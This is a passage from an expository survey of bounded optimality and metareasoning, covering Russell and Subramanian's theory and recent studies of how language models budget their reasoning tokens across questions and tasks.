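In the general case, measuring time in milliseconds instead of seconds makes *L* a thousand times larger, so the calculation takes a thousand times as long. Rounding the times can reduce the work if the designer accepts a nearly optimal sequence. Russell and Subramanian couldn't prove that the exact problem is hard, but they report a result by John Binder that any method limited to looking up individual values of the deadline distribution needs an exponential number of lookups in the worst case.

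### The simulated mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested their method on a simulated machine that sorts letters by handwritten postcode. The machine photographs each letter, and a neural network on a chip identifies the code. If the next letter arrives before the network has finished, the machine sends the current one to a reject bin. An existing machine of this kind used a single network, and Russell and Subramanian asked how much a sequence of networks would improve it.

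They assumed that a network that runs for *t* seconds reads a proportion 1 − e^(−0.9*t*) of codes correctly. That gives 59% after one second, 93% after three and almost 99% after five. From 40 such networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, they built four types of program:

- the bounded-optimal sequence
- the best single network
- the network whose running time equals the average gap between letters, which they call the 50% rule
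- the network that finishes before the next letter 90% of the time

Each program could also reject a letter immediately. The 40 networks have over a trillion possible sequences in increasing order of quality, but their running times add up to only 820 seconds. With time divided into one-second intervals, dynamic programming takes roughly 40² × 820, or 1.3 million, steps.

The programs earned utility for accuracy and speed and lost some for rejected letters. The optimal sequence and the best single network both achieved their highest utility per second at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better on the same chip. When letters arrived more slowly, the sequence's advantage came mainly from rejecting fewer of them. When they arrived every one to four seconds, a few short networks were more useful than one longer one.

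Each of the two simple rules worked well only for some gaps between letters. The 50% rule was about as good as the best single network when letters arrived at most two seconds apart, but far worse when the gap was longer than five seconds. At those longer gaps, it selected a slow network that was hardly more accurate than a faster one and often didn't finish. The 90% rule did badly at gaps of up to three seconds and caught up with the best single network at gaps longer than about four.

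In another test, Russell and Subramanian kept the average gap between letters at 20 seconds and varied how much the gaps differed. The sequence's performance hardly changed, but its advantage over the best single network grew as arrivals became less regular. Under their accuracy formula, a single 10-second network reads the code on almost every letter if letters arrive exactly 20 seconds apart. If gaps are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 seconds, and only correct readings count, the best single network runs for four seconds and correctly reads 88% of letters. A program that runs networks of one, three and seven seconds in turn reads 93%, because it usually has an answer when the next letter arrives early and a better one when it arrives late.

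They conclude that an agent facing irregular demands should have several default behaviours of increasing sophistication. The simulation supports this for the accuracy curve they assumed, which rises steeply at first. If no network could read anything in less than ten seconds, there would be no early answers to benefit from. The 7% gain is relative to a single network, and the simulation didn't test programs that choose the next network based on how confident the last one was.

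A designer usually has to learn from examples how good each procedure is. Russell and Subramanian prove that if every learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and every estimate of a procedure's quality is within ε′ of the true value, the resulting program is at most ε + 2ε′ worse than the optimal one. If ε is 0.02 and ε′ is 0.01, the program's value is at most 0.04 below the optimum.

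### Optimal up to a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality depends on every detail of a machine. A program isn't optimal if it wastes one instruction and that instruction occasionally makes it miss a deadline. When computer scientists compare sorting methods, they avoid a similar problem by ignoring constant factors and looking at how running time grows with the length of the list.

Russell and Subramanian use the same idea to define *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program *l* has this property if there are fixed numbers *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every rival program *l*′ and every level of complexity *n* above *n*₀,

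V*(*l*, *kM*, *n*, **E**) ≥ V*(*l*′, *M*, *n*, **E**).

V* is the lowest value a program gets in any environment of complexity *n*, and *kM* is the same machine running *k* times as fast. Another version gives the machine *k* times as much memory instead. Roughly, a program's design is sound if a machine faster by some fixed factor is enough for it to match any other program on the original machine, however complex the environment becomes.

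Suppose an agent has to sort a list of *n* items before a deadline, and the best program takes *n* log₂ *n* steps. A program that takes three times as many steps can match the best program on a machine three times as fast, so it is asymptotically bounded-optimal. A program that takes *n*² steps is not, because no fixed speedup is enough for every list. It needs a machine about 100 times as fast for a thousand items and about 50,000 times as fast for a million.

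The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because the program may decide when to act, and the value of its action depends on its timing. A program that stops after two seconds won't use an extra six, and an answer that was useful at two seconds may be worthless at eight. A faster machine lets the program do more computation while the world changes at its usual pace.

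Ordinary efficient algorithms are a special case. If the only task is to solve a problem correctly, and a correct solution is worth less the longer it takes, a program is asymptotically bounded-optimal exactly when its worst-case running time is within a constant factor of the best possible.

Russell and Subramanian also define an average-case version, which compares expected values instead of the lowest ones. In both versions *k* can be any fixed number, so a program that needs a machine a million times as fast still qualifies. They acknowledge that the property is of little use if *k* is enormous, so a designer also needs to know how large *k* is.

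### One program for every kind of time pressure

The best program in the three-procedure example depended on the deadline, so a designer who didn't know the deadline couldn't tell which program was best. Russell and Subramanian looked for a *universal* program that is asymptotically bounded-optimal for a whole family of tasks that differ only in how time affects utility. All the tasks in a family must rank the available actions in the same order.

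The universal program uses the doubling schedule described earlier for contract algorithms. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. In our example, nothing finishes within 1 second, the first procedure is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and the third is best for 8. The universal program therefore begins by running the first procedure twice and then the third.

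On the original machine, it finishes the first procedure after 2 seconds and the third after 11. On a machine four times as fast, it finishes them after 0.5 and 2.75 seconds:

| Deadline | Best program, original machine | Universal program, original machine | Universal program, four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, 10 s | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Known, 6 s | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Uniform, 0 to 10 s | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.575 |

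At every moment, the universal program on the faster machine has an answer at least as good as any program's on the original machine. It therefore does at least as well whenever the deadline falls, and the designer doesn't need to know the distribution of deadlines. A machine four times as fast is enough for any set of procedures. For these three, 2.2 times as fast is enough, because the third procedure would then finish after 5 seconds, the earliest the original machine could have an answer better than 0.3.

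The factor of four also assumes that each component is exactly optimal for its own deadline. If a component needs a faster machine to match its rivals, the two factors multiply. For example, if the components need a machine up to three times as fast, the universal program is guaranteed to match its rivals on a machine twelve times as fast.

The program still needs a rule for when to stop. With an uncertain deadline, it can stop when the herald arrives. When the answer loses value at a constant rate, there is no herald, and a program that kept running would eventually have an answer worth nothing. Russell and Subramanian therefore have the program stop at an aspiration level, which is the quality that the best program for that task would reach on the original machine. If the answer loses 0.1 in value per second, this level is 0.3. The universal program on the faster machine reaches it after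 half a second, for a net value of 0.25, compared with 0.1 for the best program on the original machine.

This satisfies the theorem, but it isn't the best use of the faster machine. If the program ignored its aspiration level and ran until the third procedure finished, its net value would be 0.7 − 0.275 = 0.425. The aspiration level comes from what the slower machine could achieve, so it can be too low for the faster one.

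In the mail-sorting simulation, the universal program on a machine four times as fast had higher throughput and accuracy than the optimal sequence on the original machine at every arrival rate tested, as expected from the theorem. This result does not show how much a designer who has only the faster machine loses by running the universal program instead of the best program for that machine. In the three-procedure example, the loss is small. With a deadline between 0 and 10 seconds, the best program for the faster machine runs the first procedure and then the third and has a value of 0.595, compared with 0.575 for the universal program.

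### Is it a useful standard for artificial intelligence?

Russell and Subramanian claimed that bounded optimality is desirable, that designers can construct programs that provably have it, and that artificial intelligence can usefully be described as the study of it. They expected little argument about the first claim, devoted their paper to the second, and wrote that the third might or might not stand the test of time. In 1997 and 2016, Russell still preferred bounded optimality to perfect rationality because he thought it was closer to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. In 2017 he called perfect rationality a nonstarter as a goal for the field, since a machine can't maximize utility even in chess.

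The most obvious difficulty is that knowing a best program exists doesn't help anyone find it. Nobody can test every program that fits into even a small memory. A designer can run two chess programs against the same opponents and see which scores higher, but can't tell how far the better one is from the best possible. The definition also ignores the effort of searching, so it can favour a program that took a century to find over one almost as good that took a week.

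Russell replied in 2017 that researchers can start with very restricted machines and environments, solve those cases, and work up. The 1995 paper also predicts that learning will play a large part in finding good designs, whose details might be "rather arcane". On this view, researchers should mainly study whether a learning process converges on the best configuration within some class of designs. This makes the standard usable, but a proof then shows only that a program is the best in its class. The program in the mail-sorting example is the best sequence of 40 given networks, but a cleverer program on the same chip might beat it, for example by examining each letter before choosing a network.

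Another objection is that the standard doesn't pick out one fixed program, because changing the machine can change which program is best. If the machine in our example ran twice as fast and the deadline were still equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, the best program would run the first procedure and then the third, with a value of 0.49. The program that was best on the slower machine would be worth only 0.40 on the faster machine. A designer who buys a new processor may therefore need a different program.

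Asymptotic bounded optimality partly answers this. Russell and Subramanian also conjecture, without proof, that good designs will remain good over a reasonably wide range of machines, as long as the machine isn't so small that every change matters or so powerful that it can simply calculate the best decision. Their conjecture is about machines that stay the same while in use, and the machines of more general agents may not.

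The best program also depends on which tasks are likely. Suppose the deadline still averages five seconds but follows an exponential distribution, so it is sometimes much later than ten seconds. The best program is again the first procedure followed by the third, worth 0.27, compared with 0.25 for the first followed by the second. A designer who knew only the average deadline couldn't tell which program to choose.

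Perfect rationality also depends on probabilities, because it maximizes expected utility over a set of environments. But they may matter more for a limited machine. A perfectly rational agent can respond well to a rare situation without neglecting common ones, whereas a machine with little memory may have to leave out the instructions for the rare situation to make room for others. The worst-case version of the asymptotic definition avoids the probabilities by judging programs on their lowest scores. A universal program removes the need to know the deadline, but the designer still has to know what kind of problem the agent will face.

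A bounded-optimal program need not reason at all. On a small machine with a simple task, it might be a list of fixed responses. Russell and Subramanian accept this. They deliberately judge an agent by what it does, which lets researchers compare designs that plan ahead with designs that don't. In 2017 Russell nevertheless hoped for a more general kind of program. He pointed out that engineers have to write new algorithms when a two-player game gains a third player or an element of chance, while people can learn chess and backgammon without a new algorithm. He favoured a single process that estimates the value of each possible computation and carries out the most valuable. The definition of bounded optimality doesn't imply that the best program will work this way. On a machine that only plays chess, a specialized program may well do better. A general process seems more likely to do better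 when the agent faces so many kinds of problem that separate programs for all of them wouldn't fit in its memory.

The proofs cover only simple agents. They assume that each decision is independent of the last, that a procedure's quality and running time are known, and that no procedure can use another's results. A robot that picks up one object and then has to plan around it violates the first assumption, and a program that refines its earlier answer violates the last. Russell and Subramanian acknowledged that the strict standard would probably be hard to reach for larger classes of programs. They thought combinations of asymptotically optimal components were more promising, because the designer can first settle how the parts fit together and then divide the time between them.

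### Agents that keep learning

In Russell and Subramanian's learning theorem, a separate algorithm learns the procedures and then builds the agent. They thought one of the most interesting open questions was what happens when the agent itself learns. If its program is too small to hold everything it will ever need, there may be no stable best configuration, and the agent would have to rewrite itself as its circumstances changed. Its actions might also affect which problems it meets later, so the designer couldn't treat the task distribution as given.

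Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, provide a definition that suits such agents. Their work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They describe a bounded agent by four things:

- a finite set of internal states
- a starting state
- a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state
- an update rule, which determines the next state from the current state, the last action and the new observation

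The internal state includes everything that can change in the agent, such as its memory and the weights of a neural network, so a learning agent fits the definition without a separate learning algorithm. The reinforcement-learning problem is to find the agent in a specified set that performs best in a given environment. This has the same form as Russell and Subramanian's search for the best program, but the limit is on the number of states instead of the speed of the machine. In each round the agent acts once and receives one observation, however much calculation its policy requires. To represent slow thinking, a designer would have to spread the calculation over several rounds in which the agent does nothing useful.

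With this definition, Abel and colleagues ask when a bounded agent has *converged*, and give two answers. One is that the agent's behaviour has converged when the smallest number of states that could produce its future behaviour can't decrease. Suppose an agent tries two levers for a thousand rounds, counts the rewards, and then pulls the better lever forever. It needs many states to keep count, but once it has settled on a lever, an agent with a single state could do the same thing.

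An agent's performance has converged when it changes only if the agent's internal state changes. If a trading program returns to exactly the same internal state a year later but earns less because the market has changed, its performance has not converged. Russell and Subramanian expected this of an agent whose program is too small for its world. But an agent isn't necessarily bounded-optimal just because its behaviour or performance has converged. For example, the behaviour of an agent that pulls the worse lever forever has converged, but another agent with just one state could do better.

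## How language models allocate their own reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each reasoning token takes time and money, and is worth producing only if it leads to a better answer. Reasoning for 500 tokens doesn't help a model name the capital of France, but it may determine whether the model solves a competition problem. After each token, the model therefore has to make a metalevel choice: continue reasoning or stop and answer. It usually has no explicit rule for this and instead learns when to stop during training. An observer can't easily tell whether a model stopped because more reasoning would have been useless or just out of habit.

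### The value of computation as a training reward

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned Russell and Wefald's value of a computation into a reward for training. If *x* is a question and *y* its correct answer, a chain of thought *z* earns

ln π(*y* | *z*, *x*) − ln π(*y* | *x*) − γ ln *l*(*z*).

The first term uses the probability that the model answers correctly after writing the chain, and the second uses the probability that it does so without reasoning. The chain is *l*(*z*) tokens long, and γ sets the penalty for length.

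Suppose γ is 0.1 and the model has a 20% chance of answering correctly without reasoning first. A chain of 50 tokens that raises this to 80% gets a reward of 1.39 − 0.39 = 1.00. A chain of 200 tokens that raises it to 90% gets 1.50 − 0.53 = 0.97, so the reward is slightly higher for the shorter chain. On an easier question, where the model starts at 90%, a 50-token chain that raises this to 95% gets 0.05 − 0.39 = −0.34.

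In each round of training, the model writes four chains for each of 512 questions. If it gets a question wrong, the researchers show it the correct answer and ask for a chain that leads to it. They then pick the correct chain with the highest reward for each question and fine-tune the original model on these chains. The fine-tuned model writes the chains for the next round. An earlier method, STaR, uses much the same loop but selects chains for correctness alone. The table compares the two methods with a model that received only worked examples in its prompt. The figures are averages over tests of science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

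| Model | Examples in the prompt | STaR | Value-of-computation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.6%, 194 tokens | 63.2%, 157 tokens | 64.7%, 123 tokens |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.7%, 148 tokens | 63.9%, 120 tokens | 64.4%, 96 tokens |
| Mistral-7B | 57.5%, 183 tokens | 60.1%, 157 tokens | 60.5%, 114 tokens |

The reward shortened the reasoning by 20–27% compared with STaR and by 36–37% compared with prompting. The differences in accuracy from STaR are within the margin of error, so the removed tokens had apparently added very little accuracy. The models also learned to cut more on easy questions, which De Sabbata and colleagues defined as those Phi-2 could answer without reasoning. After training with the reward, Mistral wrote 125 tokens on hard questions and 32 on easy ones, compared with 149 and 98 after STaR.

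The reward differs from the classical value in three ways that affect what the model learns. First, it rises when the model becomes more confident in the correct answer, not only when the model makes a better choice. A chain that raises the probability of the correct answer from 60% to 90% receives 0.41 before the length penalty, even though the model would have picked that answer anyway. Second, the penalty is logarithmic, so going from 500 tokens to 1,000 reduces the reward by no more than going from 50 to 100, although it adds ten times as many tokens. De Sabbata and colleagues tried a penalty proportional to length, but found the logarithm more stable. Third, the reward can only be calculated with the correct answer, which the model has only during training. A deployed model therefore relies on a learned habit of writing chains like the ones that scored well, rather than calculating the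 value of its next thought.

Those chains were short and the models small, even for 2024. Researchers have since trained models to keep to a length limit or to use more tokens on harder questions. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that nearly all of this work treats one question at a time, so the tokens used on one question don't reduce the number left for others.

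### One budget for a whole exam

Fan and colleagues gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. Five were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, and two were previews of DeepSeek-V4. Each model saw all the questions and their point values at the start and had a single allowance of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. It could work in any order, skip questions and come back to them. The task resembles that of Dean and Boddy's robot at the conveyor belt, except that the model receives no performance profiles for the questions.

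The models mostly started at the top of the page and worked down. The table shows how the number of tokens a model spent on a question correlated with three properties of the question:

| Property of the question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

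Point values made almost no difference. Harder questions did get more tokens in short exams, but Fan and colleagues think this was because models kept going once they had started a hard question, not because they had set tokens aside for it. If the models had planned ahead, the effect should have survived when tokens became scarce. The open models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in five-question exams, but only 40% in 20-question exams. DeepSeek-V4 Flash fell from 64% to 23%.

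Reaching fewer questions wouldn't matter much if the models chose those that earned the most points per token. To check this, the researchers gave each model every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, and ranked the questions by points earned per token. In one set of ten-question exams, the questions the models worked on overlapped with the best choices by 59%, the same as random selection would give, and with the earliest questions by 76%. Almost a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with the large allowance. A single attempt is only a rough guide to what a question needs, and a model can't know in advance that it will fail, but neither fact easily explains an allocation no better than chance.

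When the hardest questions carried the fewest points, putting them first instead of last therefore lowered the scores of the two DeepSeek-V4 models by 16 to 19 points on average. In exams with 20 questions, all seven models scored lower with a shared budget, by 5 points on average, than when they answered each question separately with a twentieth of the budget. Some of that gap may come from having 20 questions in one prompt. With five questions, scores were 2.6 points higher with the shared budget.

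Telling the open models to plan their allocation raised the share of questions they worked on in the longest exams from 40% to 54%. The models still followed the order of the exam almost as closely as before, and the already weak link between the tokens they used on a question and its point value got weaker. A smaller test with questions about computer code showed the same pattern.

### Training a model to skip questions

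Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, show that a model can learn to do better. They describe the exam as a knapsack problem, the kind that made the newspaper company's night hard to plan. The token budget is the knapsack's capacity, and for each question the model chooses at most one level of effort, which uses some tokens and may earn a point. In their version, the model must take the questions in order, can't go back, and doesn't know beforehand how many tokens an attempt will use or whether it will succeed.

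Suppose a model has 512 tokens for three questions, each worth one point. The first would take 600 tokens, with a 10% chance of success, the second 300 tokens with a 50% chance, and the third 150 tokens with a 90% chance. If the model starts on the first, it runs out of tokens and scores nothing, whereas if it skips the first and answers the other two, it can expect 1.4 points.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in two stages. In the first, it learned to label each question before working on it, as needing fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or as one to skip. They taught it to skip the questions that it had repeatedly failed. In the second stage, it practised on sets of three questions with 1,024 tokens, and earned a point for a question only if its answer was right and its reasoning had the length it had predicted. The table gives the average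 score out of three:

| Model | Mixed order, 1,024 tokens | Mixed order, 512 tokens | Hard questions early, 1,024 tokens | Hard questions early, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| After training | 1.13 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.41 | 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.33 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.49 |

The small model beat two far larger ones when tokens were scarcest, but not all of its improvement comes from rationing them. With hard questions early and 4,096 tokens, the untrained model scored 0.64 and the trained one 1.13. The token limit wasn't constraining either model, since both had scored about the same with half as many tokens. So this gain of roughly 0.5 seems to come from getting better at the questions or at the answer format. The gain at 512 tokens was larger, at 0.78, and the difference between the two gains suggests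 better allocation.

Predicting the length helped mainly with a budget the model hadn't been trained on. A version trained in two similar stages without the labels, and rewarded only for correct answers, did slightly better with 1,024 tokens and hard questions early (1.19) but much worse with 512 (0.68). The predictions matched the actual length 87–92% of the time, but this may overstate how well the model judges difficulty, because it could also earn the reward by lengthening or shortening its reasoning to fit the label.

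### Adapting to a problem without a budget

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, reach a more favourable conclusion about models trained without a reward for saving tokens. They gave 3,000 problems to reasoning and ordinary versions of DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. Each problem lists several on/off variables and the outcomes of some trials, and the model must find the two variables that determine the outcome through a known logical rule. The model can test one pair after another against all the trials, or go through the trials and cross off the pairs that each one rules out.

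With few variables, the models mostly tested pairs. As the number of possible pairs grew, they switched to crossing them off, and their reasoning steadily lengthened. They switched less, or hardly at all, when the rule was "exactly one of the two is on" or its opposite. Hu and colleagues consider this rational because they think a trial rules out few pairs under such a rule, but that isn't true on average. Suppose there are eight variables, four of them on, and all 28 pairs are equally likely. Under the rule "both are on", a positive outcome leaves 6 pairs and a negative one leaves 22, for an average of 18.6. Under "exactly one is on", the two outcomes leave 16 and 12, for an average of 14.3. The models may instead have avoided crossing off pairs because it is harder to keep track of under these rules.

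The positive result and the exam results conflict less than they appear to. Hu and colleagues set one problem at a time with no shared budget, so long reasoning on one problem left no less for the others. Fan and colleagues' models also spent more on harder questions when the exam was short, but they failed to hold back on one question to save budget for another, which Hu and colleagues' task doesn't require. The contrast with Zhao and colleagues' result comes mostly from training, since their model also spent most of its tokens on the early questions before they trained it. The leading proprietary models of late 2026 may ration better than the ones Fan and colleagues tested, which would be worth checking.

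In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a model that predicts labels with a simple rule that starts to fail. The model can bring in a richer set of rules, at a penalty to its utility. If it has no other useful option, this is worthwhile when the gain per round, multiplied by the rounds left, exceeds the penalty. A gain of 0.2 per round justifies a penalty of 4 only if more than 20 rounds remain. When language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters saw only the history, they made the same decision whatever had happened, even after their own predictions had begun to shift. When the prompt stated the gain, they responded to it but largely ignored the penalty and the number of rounds. Three models that reasoned at length before deciding weighed the gain, penalty and number of rounds correctly. When they weren't told the gain, only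 one finished its reasoning, and it couldn't estimate the gain. Much smaller networks, trained from scratch on the task with utility as their only reward, learned to decide almost perfectly. So models that reason seem able to weigh a known gain against a penalty, but estimating the gain is harder for them.

### A separate controller

For long tasks, a developer can take these decisions out of the chain of thought. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built an agent in which a controller assigns work to other model calls, the workers. An agent writing a proof may have a promising argument with one unproved step. It can try to prove that step, have another worker check the rest, or start again with a different idea. The controller handles each such decision in four stages:

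- *Assess*: update a short account of what the work so far has established.
- *Propose*: list possible next steps, without being told the remaining budget, so that expensive ideas also make the list.
- *Evaluate*: judge which step is worth its cost, given the remaining budget.
- *Dispatch*: write the instructions and choose which earlier results each worker sees, or stop and submit an answer.

The evaluation is a language model's judgement in words, not a calculation of expected value. The controller's calls count against the same budget as the workers'. For comparison, Dahal and colleagues built a direct agent with the same workers, which chooses each step in a single call after reading the whole history. The table gives the direct agent's score, then that of the agent with the four-stage controller:

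| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style proofs | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini (long reasoning) | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding programs) | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The controller does better in all twelve comparisons, although some of the differences are tiny. On LongCoT-mini with GPT-5.5, the difference is two problems out of 507.

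On ProgramBench, both agents could make up to 1,200 calls. With GPT-5.5, the direct agent stopped after about 18% of them, while the four-stage agent used nearly all of its own and scored 7.8 points higher. The direct agent was free to continue, so its early stop doesn't make the comparison unfair. Stopping too soon is a metareasoning error, which the myopic policy also makes. Extra calls alone don't explain the four-stage agent's higher score. With Opus 4.8, the direct agent went from 376 calls to 768 as its allowance grew, and gained only 2.6 points.

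The controller's benefit also has to outweigh the computation it uses. With Opus 4.8 and a budget of 400 calls, the four-stage agent scored 56.6 and the direct agent scored 62.7. The four-stage agent scored higher only with a larger budget. Similarly, BMPS was useful only when choosing a simulation took less time than running one.

### When the question is still arriving

All of these systems have the complete question before they start. In a spoken conversation, a model could start while the user is still talking. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off, in which starting early leaves more time to finish the work but may mean relying on incomplete or mistaken information.

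In his example, a system hears a sports report in four parts, which arrive at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds. The stream ends at 4 seconds. The user asks for one team's score either at the start or at the end, and the answer is due at 4.5 seconds. Once the system has the question, it can count that team's points in 0.25 seconds per part. Instead of waiting for the question, it can build an index that covers any such question, which takes 0.75 seconds per part, or guess the question and start counting. Writing the answer takes another 0.25 seconds.

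| Method | Answer ready | Total work |
|---|---|---|
| Count, question at the start | 4.25 s | 1.25 s |
| Count, question at the end | 5.25 s | 1.25 s |
| Build an index, question at either time | 4.25 s | 3.25 s |
| Guess, correctly | 4.50 s | 1.75 s |
| Guess, wrongly | 5.50 s | 2.75 s |

If the question comes at the end and the system has a budget of 3.25 seconds of work, it should build the index, which always lets it answer on time. If the budget is only 2.75 seconds, the index takes too much work, and guessing is the best of these methods. A system that guesses right 60% of the time then answers on time 60% of the time. The best use of the early seconds therefore depends on when information arrives, as well as on the deadline and the budget.

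The figures are invented, and Zhang reports no measurements of real models. His research proposals emphasize corrections. By the time a user who says "Tuesday, no, Wednesday" reaches "Wednesday", the model may have planned around Tuesday. Deleting "Tuesday" from the model's notes may not be enough if a summary or a later conclusion uses it, so the model may have to redo part of its work. Zhang argues that a system should allow for the time this takes when deciding whether to start early.

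### When extra computation makes the answer worse

In the classical theory, a computation can't have negative value, apart from the time and other resources it uses, because an agent that interprets the result correctly can always keep its original choice.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* that this guarantee fails for some language-model agents. At each step of a task, their agents can act at once or do extra computation, such as simulating what follows from several actions and taking the one that looks best. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that require several pieces of evidence, doing this extra computation at every step raised the success rate of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 49% to 97%. On Plancraft, a crafting game, the same model succeeded in 29.8% of tasks without extra computation and in 16.3% under a rule that gave it a fixed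 budget. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, success fell from 37.0% to 32.2% under a rule that called for extra computation when five sampled actions disagreed, and the rule used 16 times as many tokens.

That last rule follows the common assumption that an agent should think more when it is less certain. Li and colleagues measured the correlation between uncertainty and the benefit of extra computation, and found that even its sign varied. On FEVER, it was −0.16 for one model and 0.43 for another. They suggest that uncertainty has two sources. An agent may see several promising actions, in which case simulating them helps it choose. Or it may lack the information it needs, in which case every simulation lacks the same information and can make a wrong idea look better supported.

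The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Giving the agent the relevant evidence on HotpotQA raised the correlation from −0.04 to 0.31, as predicted. Restricting the evidence should have lowered the correlation, but it rose to 0.12.

To fix this, they let the agent use extra computation at random moments, recorded whether it helped, and fitted a simple formula to predict when it would. This gave the highest success rate in 16 of 18 combinations of task and model. On Plancraft with the Qwen3 model, however, the success rate was only 23.3%, still lower than if the agent had never used the extra computation.

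These results don't contradict the theory, because the agents can't fall back on their original choice as an ideal reasoner could. In Li and colleagues' agents, the procedure that evaluates the actions also makes the decision, and no separate procedure can overrule it. Suppose a model's first answers are right on 70 questions out of 100. Further reasoning corrects 10 of the wrong answers but changes 15 of the right ones to wrong, which leaves 65 right. A reasoner that knew these rates would always keep its first answer and still get 70, so the extra reasoning would be worth 0 rather than −5. If it could also tell which changes were improvements, it would get 80.

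A single chain of thought makes it harder still to set a bad result aside, because a mistaken step stays in the text and influences everything the model writes next. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, cite a finding that models lose nearly 20% in performance when they commit early to a poor approach, and that later checking seldom fixes the problem. This shows that more reasoning may fail to repair an error, not that it lowers accuracy in general. Longer reasoning helped on Hu and colleagues' problems, where DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to perfect with long chains, while DeepSeek-V3 failed almost immediately when it had to answer without reasoning.

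An agent that stores its earlier answers can go back to a better one, as an anytime algorithm does, but only if it can recognize it. In Dahal and colleagues' experiments with Gemini 3.1 Pro on proofs, the workers' confidence in their own work ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, barely better than chance, while the controller's assessments did so 88% of the time. But better assessments didn't always lead to better submissions. On LongCoT-mini with the same model, the direct agent was slightly better at picking a correct answer from its final candidates.

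## Three ways to end deliberation: a price, a limit and a quality threshold

In most of the models so far, an outside pressure makes the agent stop thinking, such as a departing bus, a worsening patient or a running taxi meter. A designer can also restrict a program's deliberation even when time is plentiful. The designer can subtract a *price* for each computation from the program's score, set a *limit* on the total amount of computation, or have the program stop once an answer reaches a chosen quality *threshold*. These rules can work about equally well on a routine decision, but they lead to very different behaviour when a decision matters more than usual or turns out to be harder than expected.

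### A price and the stakes

Suppose a perfect answer is worth *S*, which we can call the stakes, and that after *t* units of computing the program's answer is worth *S*(1 − e^(−*t*)). Each unit has a price of *c*. A little more computing improves the answer at a rate of *S*e^(−*t*), so the program should stop when this has fallen to *c*, which happens at

*t* = ln(*S*/*c*).

If the stakes are no higher than *c*, the agent shouldn't start deliberating. The next table shows the stopping times for a price of 0.01. The last column is for a program whose answers approach perfection more slowly. Their value after time *t* is *S* × *t*/(1 + *t*), so the program should stop at √(*S*/*c*) − 1.

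| Stakes | Stopping time, fast improvement | Stopping time, slow improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 31 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 315 |

Each tenfold increase in the stakes adds only 2.3 units of deliberation time when improvement is fast, and roughly triples the time when improvement is slow. These figures come from the assumed profiles, not from an experiment, but they show that the effect of a price depends on how quickly returns diminish.

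In Hay and colleagues' problem of choosing between an uncertain option and one with a known success rate of ½, the optimal policy never runs more than 247 simulations if each costs 0.001 and a success is worth 1. If a success is worth 100 instead, every possible gain is 100 times as large. This has the same effect on the policy as dividing the cost by 100, so the maximum rises to 24,997.

That figure is for the longest possible run, and typical runs may lengthen much less. In the other example, runs have no maximum length at either level of stakes. The unknown rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, each simulation costs 0.005, and the program stops when successes and failures differ by two. If the stakes are 100 times higher, the best policy is to continue until they differ by ten, which raises the average from 3.6 simulations to about 30.

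A price alone therefore doesn't set a maximum amount of deliberation. To hold the program in the first table to 4.6 units when the stakes are 1,000, the designer would have to raise the price to 10 per unit, and the program would then spend no time on any decision with stakes of 10 or less. A price proportional to the stakes would keep the time constant, but the designer would need to know the stakes of each decision in advance.

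### A limit, announced or unannounced

A limit of 10 units allows the same amount of computing whatever the stakes, and if there is no penalty for using time, stopping sooner has no benefit. In the model above, more computing always improves the answer slightly, so the program uses all 10 units even on a trivial decision, although the last five add less than 1% of the possible value. Stopping is as good as continuing only when no further computation could change the program's choice. Hay and colleagues break such ties in favour of stopping, and a designer who relies on a limit would have to add a similar rule.

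Their basic model has no limit, but they note that a designer can add one by making the time or total cost so far part of the state. The state then consists of the results *s* and the remaining budget *b*. If each computation uses one unit, the value of a state is

V(*s*, *b*) = max{maxᵢ μᵢ(*s*), −*c* + E[V(*s*′, *b* − 1)]},

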